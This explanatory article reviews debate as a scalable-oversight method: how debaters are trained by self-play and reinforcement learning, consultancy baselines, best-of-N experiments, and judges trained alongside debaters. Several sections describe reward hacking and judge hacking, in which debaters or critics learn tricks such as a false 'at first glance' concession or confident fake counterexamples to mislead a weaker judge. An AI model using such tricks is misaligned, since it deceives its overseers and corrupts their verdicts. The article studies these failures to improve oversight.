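# Training AI debaters with self-play and reinforcement learning, and the effect on judges

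## How a debater is trained and why it might help or mislead the judge

Debate is a proposed method for training AI models to answer questions when people cannot easily check the answers. Two models argue over a question in front of a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and training then changes the models so that they win more often. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can still tell which side has the better argument. They consider debate an approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

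Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Christiano had been looking for ways to break a hard question into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate "became a variant of that scheme" (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*).

The proposal is to train debaters, whereas many later experiments only prompt existing models to argue and then measure whether a judge does better. These tests are informative and take few resources, but they leave the main question open because a model that hasn't been trained against a judge has had no practice at exploiting one.

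### The game and one training step

In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Debaters choose what to defend, and may even defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments instead assign each debater a side, which guarantees that one of them argues for something false. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running the debate.

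The two debaters are usually copies of one model. This technique, called *self-play*, produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. Because the copies are always equally strong, a model that gets better at attacking also faces better attacks.

Debaters are normally trained with *reinforcement learning*. A model produces an output, some process gives that output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-reward outputs more likely. When the reward comes from human ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When it comes from another model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). On tasks with a known answer, a program can check the model's answer and give a fixed positive reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) named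 this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR can't be used on the questions debate is meant for, because nobody has the answers to check against. Where the answers are known, researchers run RLVR alongside debate as an approximate upper bound.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training step in which one model plays both debaters. As Alice, the *proposer*, the model receives a mathematics problem, reasons in private, and then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. The same model, prompted as Bob, the *critic*, reads the problem and the visible solution and writes a critique. A smaller model acts as judge. It reads the problem, solution and critique and votes on whether Alice's final answer is right, repeating this eight separate times to reduce noise. If six of the eight votes go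 to Alice, Alice's turn receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob's receives 0.25.

The training algorithm then updates the model's weights. Suppose the model has written four critiques of one solution, and they earned Bob 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.5. A typical algorithm makes the critique that scored 1 more likely, makes the two that scored 0.25 less likely, and leaves the one that scored 0.5 roughly alone. It treats Alice's solutions the same way, and because the two roles share one set of weights, each update changes both debaters. The update never uses the right answer. It also doesn't change the judge, which is therefore called a *frozen judge*.

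Training with a human judge works in much the same way. In Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75% confident in side A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one.

### Why better debaters might make verdicts truer

The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who is repeatedly caught lying loses reward, and training gradually favours answers that opponents can't refute.

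In one of their examples, a weak judge could catch a lie about a count it cannot do itself. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below roughly a million. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty halvings they are disputing only whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Given enough rounds and perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe to be far larger than the class of problems whose answers such a judge could verify directly. However, training may not produce anything close to perfect play.

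Natural-language arguments do not split so neatly, so the claim needs a further condition. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expect more skilled debaters to lead judges to more accurate verdicts as long as skill at refuting grows along with skill at arguing. A model could plausibly improve much faster at one than at the other.

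Some early evidence that debate helps judges comes from human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited people, including members of New York University's debate team, to argue over reading-comprehension questions. Human judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates, against 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for a wrong answer half the time. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less often as debaters improve. With the single expert, 52% of the errors came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence, which should happen more often as experts become more skilled. The study did not test these predictions, because it did not train any debaters. When GPT-4 took over the debaters' role, the difference between debate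 and the single expert disappeared.

### Why the same training might mislead the judge

The reward in the step above depends only on the verdict, so a true argument that the judge rejects earns nothing and a false one that it accepts earns the full reward. Reinforcement learning is very good at finding such discrepancies. The result is called *reward hacking*. The model learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward signal, so the reward rises while the behaviour it was supposed to encourage fails to improve or gets worse. When the reward is a judge's verdict, this is called *judge hacking*.

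Irving and colleagues recognized the problem, and one of their headings reads "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They replied that the danger isn't unique to debate, because ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach an agent to fool its reward function. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. They also noted that people tend to judge arguments by whether the conclusion fits what they already believe, which a debater could learn to exploit. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether humans could still judge accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. Bowman worries about blind spots, which are topics or types of argument that judges keep getting wrong no matter how often someone corrects them, and thinks there is little good evidence on how common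 they are.

In the 2018 paper's only experiment, debate made the judge more accurate but left a blind spot that a dishonest debater could exploit. The judge was an image classifier, trained in advance to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When shown six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then each committed to a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters were not trained. A search program picked each pixel by trying thousands of continuations against the judge. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, and the lies that still worked were concentrated on two digits, 8 and 9. The rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not correct the judge by showing the blank patch where an 8 would have had a stroke.

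Whether training helps or misleads the judge depends mainly on whether an opponent can expose a trick as fast as training improves it, and whether the judge then believes the opponent. A critic can also mislead the judge because it earns reward for getting a solution rejected even when the solution is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists both self-play training that improved judge accuracy and reinforcement learning that improved mathematical answers while the debaters learned to hack the judge. It calls preventing such exploitation "an open challenge".

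### Two different baselines called consultancy

Any model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge, so the sensible test is whether debate does better than training a single model on the same judge. Researchers call this comparison *consultancy*, but use the word for two quite different set-ups.

In *assigned consultancy*, one model argues to the judge, with no opponent, for an answer the experimenter picked, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, where an unreliable expert has to convince only one non-expert. The even split between right and wrong answers also makes it comparable to a debate between one right and one wrong answer.

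In *judge-only training*, the model chooses its own answer and is rewarded when the judge accepts it. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) named this method "open consultancy" and argued that it can work even with models that may be scheming, provided that training makes their answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues (2026) call it their RLAIF baseline, and some work on mathematics calls it just "consultancy".

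A little arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Under assigned consultancy,

judge accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*).

Under judge-only training, if the model's own answer is right with probability *q*,

judge accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

If the judge accepts everything, so that *a* and *b* both equal 1, it scores 50% under assigned consultancy, which makes the failure visible. Under judge-only training it scores *q*, so with a model that is right 84% of the time, the judge scores 84% without evaluating anything.

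Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found something similar with prompted models. When the consultant chose its own side, the judge found it about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but also doubted some of the right ones. Judges also did worse when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenter had assigned it, probably because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average.

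The two set-ups also train different habits. A model in assigned consultancy practises defending falsehoods half the time, and it cannot raise its reward by choosing the right answer because it does not choose. A model in judge-only training can raise its reward by solving more problems or by fooling the judge more often, and the key question is which of these it learns. Judge-only training is also much closer to how developers train models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) suspected that assigned consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has an even chance of being given the wrong answer. They are right if the aim is to evaluate debate as a training method, but assigned consultancy works better as a stress test of the judge.

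### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

*Judge accuracy* is how often the verdict matches the true answer. *Proposer accuracy* is how often the trained model's own answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. Experiments that assign sides can measure only judge accuracy, because the debaters don't choose their answers. When the model chooses its answer, the two figures can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented case with 100 mathematics problems.

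| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60 | 75 |
| Correct solutions the judge accepts | 54 | 45 |
| Wrong solutions the judge rejects | 30 of 40 | 23 of 25 |
| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 68% |

The critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions, and the judge now rejects 30 of them, up from six. The proposer has still improved, because solving the problem remains by far the better way to earn reward. A correct solution has a 60% chance of acceptance, compared with 8% for a wrong one. Even a badly fooled judge can keep training the proposer as long as this gap remains. Judge accuracy could also rise while the proposer got worse, if the proposer's mistakes became cruder and easier to spot.

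Proposer accuracy is enough for someone who will use only the model's answers, but anyone who wants to rely on the verdicts, or to know whether the reward can still be trusted after ten times as much training, needs to measure how well the judge performs. Raw judge accuracy can also be misleadingly high, since a judge that accepts everything from a proposer who is right 95% of the time scores 95%. Kenton and colleagues (2026) therefore track a correlation between verdicts and true answers, which is less sensitive to how often the proposer is right.

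### The hidden-passage task

To test any of this, researchers need debaters who clearly reason better than the judge and questions whose answers the researchers can look up. In 2018 few tasks offered both. As a substitute, Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that their advantage comes from knowing more instead of reasoning better.

The standard version uses QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test from Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it has 6,737 questions with four options each. For example, one question asks what a character fears most, and the options are disappointment, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. The question writers read the full passage. Other readers then had 40 seconds to skim the passage and five more seconds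 to answer each question. If most of them got a question wrong but readers without a time limit got it right, it went into the HARD subset, which contains half of the questions. People who read the whole passage answer 89.1% of the hard questions correctly.

For each debate, researchers keep the correct answer and the wrong answer that careful readers rated the best distractor. The debaters see the whole story, but the judge sees only their arguments and quotations. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation, so a round could reveal no more than 1.8% of an average story. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. Since the stories were obscure science fiction, judges had almost no other information, and in 91% of debates their starting estimate of the probability that a given answer was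 correct was between 45% and 55%.

Certifying quotations stops a debater from inventing evidence but not from choosing it selectively. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, the two sides disagree about why a family is travelling together. One side says they are missionaries and quotes a woman who plans to build up a community on a new planet. The other says they are after money and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. The judge has to decide which quotation fits the story without having read it.

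The task has a weakness as a model of the future, because the debaters' only advantage is access to the story, and a judge who could read it might answer well without them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) argue that the gap between debaters and judge should come from differences in ability, such as mathematical or logical reasoning, as well as in information. The task also limits how much debaters can argue because, as Bowman points out, a long enough debate ends up quoting the whole story. Success on this task is decent evidence that opposing debaters bring out relevant facts, but much weaker evidence that a judge can follow reasoning that is too hard for it.

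### Win rates and Elo ratings

A debater's *win rate* is how often the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) has each pair of debaters argue every question twice, with the sides swapped, and averages the results. Playing a model against itself cannot show whether training has worked, because the two copies always share the wins evenly, so researchers play it against other models or earlier versions of itself.

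They often condense the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points makes the exponent −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, the win rate is 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from different tournaments cannot be compared.

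These ratings measure only how well a debater persuades a particular judge, so computing them doesn't require knowing the true answers. To relate the ratings to accuracy, Khan and colleagues treat each debater as two players, one for debates in which it defends the correct answer and one for the rest, and rate them separately. When a model debates itself, its correct-side player meets its incorrect-side player, and the formula converts the difference in their ratings into judge accuracy. Suppose the correct side starts 100 points ahead, so that the judge is right 64% of the time, and training raises the two ratings by an average of 100 points. If both sides gain 100, accuracy stays at 64%. If the correct side gains 150 and the incorrect side 50, the lead doubles and accuracy rises to 76%. If those gains are reversed, the lead disappears and accuracy falls to 50%, even though both sides have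 become more persuasive.

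## Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments instead of training

Reinforcement learning on a large model takes a lot of compute, and a failed run is hard to interpret because the problem may be debate itself or just the settings of the training algorithm. Many researchers therefore use *best-of-N*, a substitute that takes less compute. They sample N arguments from a model, score each one with the judge or with a model that imitates the judge, and keep the one with the highest score. The model's weights do not change. With N = 1, this is ordinary sampling. As N grows, the selected arguments become more persuasive, much as they would if the model had been trained towards what the judge rewards.

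*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) provides the main evidence that selection resembles training. In its experiments, one reward model served as the ground truth, and other models learned to imitate it imperfectly. Optimizing outputs against an imitation raised the true score, given by the first model, and then lowered it. The relationship between the imitation's score and the true score was similar for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. If this carries over to debate, a best-of-N experiment can show whether greater persuasiveness comes with greater accuracy or only exploits the judge's mistakes.

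Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that depends on the quality of the imitation. They found that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *K* measures how far optimization has moved the outputs away from the original model's and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the imitation. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimization brings no further gain and risks a loss. The law fitted both best-of-N and a second method that shifts probability towards high-scoring outputs. Neither study had an opponent in it, so applying their results to debate takes some faith.

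### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to study how more persuasive debaters affect a judge. They made 20 debaters out of four language models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Some debaters used best-of-N, and others revised their arguments in response to critiques from another model. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, chose between the candidate arguments. The researchers capped each argument at 150 words because AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse.

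A tournament on 291 questions from the hidden-passage task gave each debater an Elo rating. Each then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' rating, and the added skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. When GPT-4-Turbo debated itself with best-of-16, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it had no help and 93% when it could read the story. Human judges reached 88%.

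More persuasive debaters also quoted more of the story, which probably explains much of the gain. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the tool that verifies quotations.

It is less clear how much of this trend is due to selection. The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than anything else, so the trend partly reflects differences between models that read well and models that read poorly. The trend held when Khan and colleagues looked only at GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 with different values of N, but GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after about N = 16. Arnesen and colleagues consider the direction of the trend ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4, which matter most for predicting the effect of further training.

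In assigned consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as N grew, to 54% with best-of-16. Selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the deceptive arguments.

Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge was too easy to please, since it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Julian Michael, who worked on both NYU debate papers, makes the same complaint in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The objection is stronger than it may look. Let *w* be the consultant's win rate, and let *a* and *b* again be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then *w* = ½(*a* + *b*), and because *a* cannot exceed 1, *b* must be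 at least 2*w* − 1. Putting these limits into the formula for judge accuracy gives

judge accuracy ≤ 3/2 − *w*.

When a consultant's win rate is 90%, the judge's accuracy cannot be higher than 60%. Each point of win rate above 50% lowers this ceiling by a point, so arithmetic guarantees some of the decline in accuracy. Debate has no such ceiling because it is zero-sum. But a gullible AI judge isn't the whole explanation, since human judges were also less accurate with consultants (78%) than with debaters (88%).

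### Weaker trends outside reading tasks

The hidden-passage task favours debate, because a more skilled debater can show the judge more of the missing story. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge sees everything the debaters see. They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. On tasks with a hidden article, higher-rated debaters again led to more accurate verdicts. On text tasks without a hidden article, the ratings were closer together and there was no clear trend between rating and accuracy.

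Best-of-4, in which the debater model generates four arguments and picks the one it thinks most persuasive, raised the Elo rating of Gemini Pro 1.5 but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this "a mildly negative sign for debate as a training protocol", and "mildly" seems right because four samples are not many and the selection was not based directly on the judge's preferences. Their debaters had also been through RLHF for honesty, which may have handicapped whichever one had to argue for a falsehood.

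### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Both experiments gave the debaters two fixed answers and measured judge accuracy. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment built a version of best-of-N that measures the proposer's accuracy and lets them vary the pressure on each player separately.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. This produces a tree of 50,000 complete debates and costs roughly $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acts as the judge and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The judge's score is the probability it assigns to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

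With the scores in hand, the researchers can calculate what best-of-*n* would choose without generating any more text. Rank the *N* solutions in the pool from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest), and draw *n* of them at random, with replacement. The chance that the best one drawn is the solution with rank *r* is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw outranks this solution. The second term, which is subtracted, is the chance that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50 with *n* = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. With *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance, the one ranked 25 has about 0.03%, and the best ten together have 89%.

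The critic chooses in the same way but with the ranking reversed, since it wants the judge's score to be low. Gould and colleagues start with the critic. For each solution, they weight its critiques by the critic's chances of choosing them and average the judge's scores, which gives the solution a value. They then apply the formula to the solutions, ranked by value. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the solution chosen this way is actually correct. As the pressure on both players grows, the procedure approaches

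$$\max_{a}\,\min_{c}\,J(a,c)$$

where *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's score for solution *a* after critique *c*. The proposer looks for the solution that holds up best against the most damaging critique. A rebuttal adds another maximum inside the minimum, because the proposer now picks its best reply to each critique.

The main experiments used 28 questions from three sets: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in the proof language Lean). To leave room for improvement, the researchers picked questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved at least once in eight attempts but no more than 60% of the time. They also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and two other open models as judges.

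### More rounds helped, but a stronger critic did not

Optimizing against the judge alone raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI but lowered it on LiveCodeBench, even as the proposer's win rate rose. A modest amount of selection was enough to cause this judge hacking.

Adding a critic countered the hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean, where the proposer won less often and was right more often. The critic had no training for the role, only a prompt to find flaws and never concede. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer improved accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI. On Lean, however, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so the proposer seems to have talked the judge out of sound criticism.

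A longer debate contains more text, so Gould and colleagues checked whether extra computation could explain the gains. They tested a proposer and judge without a critic, giving the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but the extra thinking did better on Lean. In a separate test on LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before giving its verdict made little difference.

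Surprisingly, optimizing the critic with best-of-10 instead of ordinary sampling made no measurable difference to proposer accuracy in any of the three domains. Optimizing the rebuttal didn't help either. The pattern held for other debaters and judges, and for another 30 questions picked at random from those Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right. If this is also true of training, much of the benefit of debate could come from adding a prompted critic, without the difficulty of training two opponents at once.

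An invented example with one right and one wrong solution shows how this can happen.

| Judge's score | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After critique 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| After critique 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two critiques | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case critique | 0.5 | 0.2 |

On its own, the judge prefers the wrong solution. Averaging over the critiques puts the right one ahead, 0.6 to 0.5. A critic that always finds its most damaging critique widens the lead to 0.5 against 0.2 but doesn't change the proposer's choice, which was already the right solution.

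The stronger critic would matter if the average score still favoured the wrong solution. Suppose the wrong solution scored 0.9 and 0.4 after its two critiques, while the right solution averaged 0.6 and scored 0.5 at worst. The wrong solution would have the higher average, 0.65, but the lower worst score, so only the stronger critic would rank the right solution first. Gould and colleagues suspect that few such cases arose because their questions were too easy or they put too little pressure on the proposer.

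The table also shows how much the result depends on averaging. If the judge saw one randomly chosen critique of each solution, the wrong solution would come out ahead half the time, whenever its critique was the weak one. The experiment's "unoptimized" critic was an average over up to 50 critiques, and a training run may not be able to average over that many. A follow-up analysis posted under the Arcadia Alignment note separated the effect of averaging from the effect of selection. Averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, but picking the most damaging one had a minimal effect except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

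The null result also does not rule out a small benefit from optimizing the critic. The experiment could not have detected one, because heavier selection bases the estimate on only a handful of critiques and makes it noisier. Gould and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether critic optimization is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

Stronger selection seems to help when the critic can find real evidence. It helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mostly by favouring critiques that worked out a numerical counterexample. One of these questions was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) from a single sample. A weak critique tried two arms of length 1, calculated 6, and noted that the formula also gave 6, and the judge's score for the solution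 stayed at 0.59. A stronger critique tried the same case, calculated 4, and declared the formula wrong, and the score dropped to zero.

The calculation was wrong in both critiques. The first step always reaches one of the two endpoints. From there, each two-step trip through the centre has an even chance of ending at the other endpoint, so reaching it takes four more steps on average, and the total is 5. The formula is wrong and the stronger critique deserved to win, but its decisive number was also wrong, and the judge accepted it completely. A critic trained against such a judge might learn to find counterexamples or to state them confidently, and this judge would have rewarded both.

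### When an untrained critic helps

The results that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* depend largely on whether the judge checks what it reads. They tested prompted critics on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The critic could agree with the proposer. Compared with a baseline in which the proposer chose its own answer and defended it alone, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

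In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for instance, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The better critic and the independent checking were both missing in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough by itself.

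Even the judges that benefited may have relied on the critic more than they tested it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that fool a critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect "rubber stamping". The follow-up also added mathematics, where debate beat the proposer's solo defence for gpt-oss but did no better than showing the judge only the solution. The solo defence had made the judge worse, and adding the critic only reversed that effect.

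Michael objected that macro-F1 can reward a judge just for giving a more even mix of verdicts, and that letting the critic agree makes the set-up more "a scaffolded grader" than a debate. Elasky and colleagues responded to the first objection by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three original pairs that had improved. They accepted that their version is not adversarial. This may be why rebuttals added nothing in their experiments but helped in two of Arcadia Alignment's three domains. A critic that must attack every solution will also attack good ones, so the proposer needs a chance to reply.

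### What selection cannot show

Best-of-N carries nothing over from one question to the next. In reinforcement learning, winning a debate with a trick updates the model's weights and makes the trick more likely in every debate. A model could discover an authoritative tone or a style of fake counterexample that works on the judge whatever the subject. Gould and colleagues call these "universal judge-hacking" behaviours and acknowledge that they cannot use their method to study how these behaviours spread.

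Selection is also limited to what the model already produces. An exploit that turns up once in 10,000 samples has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in a pool of 50. Training draws far more samples, and once the exploit earns a reward it becomes more common, so it can be rewarded again. The same applies to honest skills. If none of 50 critiques contains a working counterexample, selection can't produce one, but a trained critic might learn how to find it. Gould and colleagues also switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Their critics often listed several false flaws before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. The null result may therefore be better evidence about critics that can't reason privately before answering than about strong critics.

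The pressure itself is mild. Best-of-N moves a model's outputs by at most

$$K = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

on the scale that Aouad and colleagues use. That is 1.4 for N = 10 and 2.0 for N = 20. Reaching 10 would take about 60,000 samples for every answer, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the model with each update. Gould and colleagues reply that ten samples were already enough to raise win rates by more than 20 points and to produce judge hacking in some settings, so the direction of the curve should be informative even if training travels further along it. That is reasonable for a proposer facing a judge alone, which is close to what Gao and colleagues tested. It is less secure for two players who change together, because each update to the critic changes which solutions the proposer should prefer.

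Gould and colleagues therefore consider a good best-of-N result necessary but not sufficient for training to work. A null result needs similar caution, because Kenton and colleagues (2026), who did train both players, report that the main benefit of debate emerged only during training.

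## Training the judge alongside the debaters: Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2024

A frozen judge keeps making the same mistakes throughout training, so a debater that finds one can keep exploiting it. The obvious remedy is to train the judge too, using the debaters' latest arguments and the correct answers. Two early experiments tried this. Anthropic's, from 2023, used Claude 2, and OpenAI's, published in July 2024, used models from the GPT-4 family. These models are now several generations old.

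### Claude 2 as debater and judge

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) investigated whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. The experiment used the hidden-passage task with two answers per question. Earlier debate models at Anthropic had tended to ignore their opponents and lose coherence over several rounds, so each debater wrote just one argument without seeing the other's. It only had to make its case and answer the objections it could foresee.

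A program compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The check was so strict that an innocent mistake could make a quotation unverified, which could hurt a debater who was right. In one debate about whether a character had taken his companion to a time machine factory or a prison, the correct answer was the prison, but the main quotation supporting it was labelled unverified. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

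One model wrote both arguments, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) updated it. The reward came from the judge's *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible outputs before converting them into probabilities. If the judge's logits for the two answers are $z_A$ and $z_B$, and *p* is the probability it gives to A when choosing between them, debater A's reward is

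$$z_A - z_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and debater B's is the same number with the opposite sign. When the judge is 73% confident in A, the rewards are about +1.0 and −1.0. At 95% they are about +2.9 and −2.9, so a debater gains by making the judge more certain even in a debate it is already winning. Radhakrishnan at first added a bonus from a model of human preferences, but later found that training went much the same without it.

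The judge was trained alongside the debaters by supervised learning. On some of the questions, it read the two arguments and was then updated to give the correct answer a higher probability. The debaters' reward never used the correct answer directly. A second, "blind" judge was trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments. Training used 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan tested both judges on another 500.

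| Training step | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge, which serves as a control, started well above 50%, so some wrong answers were evidently easy to rule out from the question alone. Training did not help it on new questions, so the other judge's improvement probably came from handling arguments better rather than from learning what right answers tend to look like. That improvement is modest, at about 23 more correct verdicts per 500 questions. Chance can move a single accuracy figure on 500 questions by about two points, although averaging over several debates per question reduces the noise somewhat.

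### Why better debaters do not explain the rise

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N each made the debaters more persuasive, as measured by Elo rating, and combining them raised the ratings further. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman puts the improvement at about 100 points, which corresponds to a 64% win rate against the unoptimized debater.

The rise in accuracy measures the effect of training the judge, not the effect of better debaters. Each accuracy figure pools debates from the same mixture of weak and strong debaters, and only the judge changes from step to step. When Radhakrishnan compared weaker and stronger debaters with the same judge, accuracy showed no strong trend with debater skill.

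Radhakrishnan suspects that the models of the time were too weak for a trend to appear. The format may also explain the lack of a trend, because neither debater could respond to what the other had written. Skill at refuting lies, which the case for debate depends on, therefore had little chance to matter. The debaters' training might still have helped indirectly, by giving the judge better arguments to learn from. Testing this would require training another judge on arguments from debaters that never improved, and Radhakrishnan reports no such run. This may be why Arnesen and colleagues cite the experiment as one that failed to show a significant increase in judge accuracy, even though the headline figure rose by 4.6 points.

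Training the judge did make it more robust. Verdicts depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater, but less so with the judge from step 50. Training also stopped a trick that debaters defending wrong answers had learned in initial runs with an untrained judge. They conceded that the right answer looked correct "at first glance", then claimed that a closer reading favoured their own, and this persuaded the judge. In a comment under the update, Radhakrishnan writes that training the judge in parallel made the problem "a nonissue". This is probably because a judge trained on the right answers learns that this opening appears mostly in arguments for wrong ones, so debaters who keep using it lose reward.

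### Provers and verifiers

OpenAI's experiment went further and trained a model to find the judge's weaknesses. It builds on *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which a powerful *prover* always argues that the answer to a question is "yes" and a weaker *verifier* tries to give the true answer. The aim is a verifier that is *complete*, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the answer is "yes", and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is "no".

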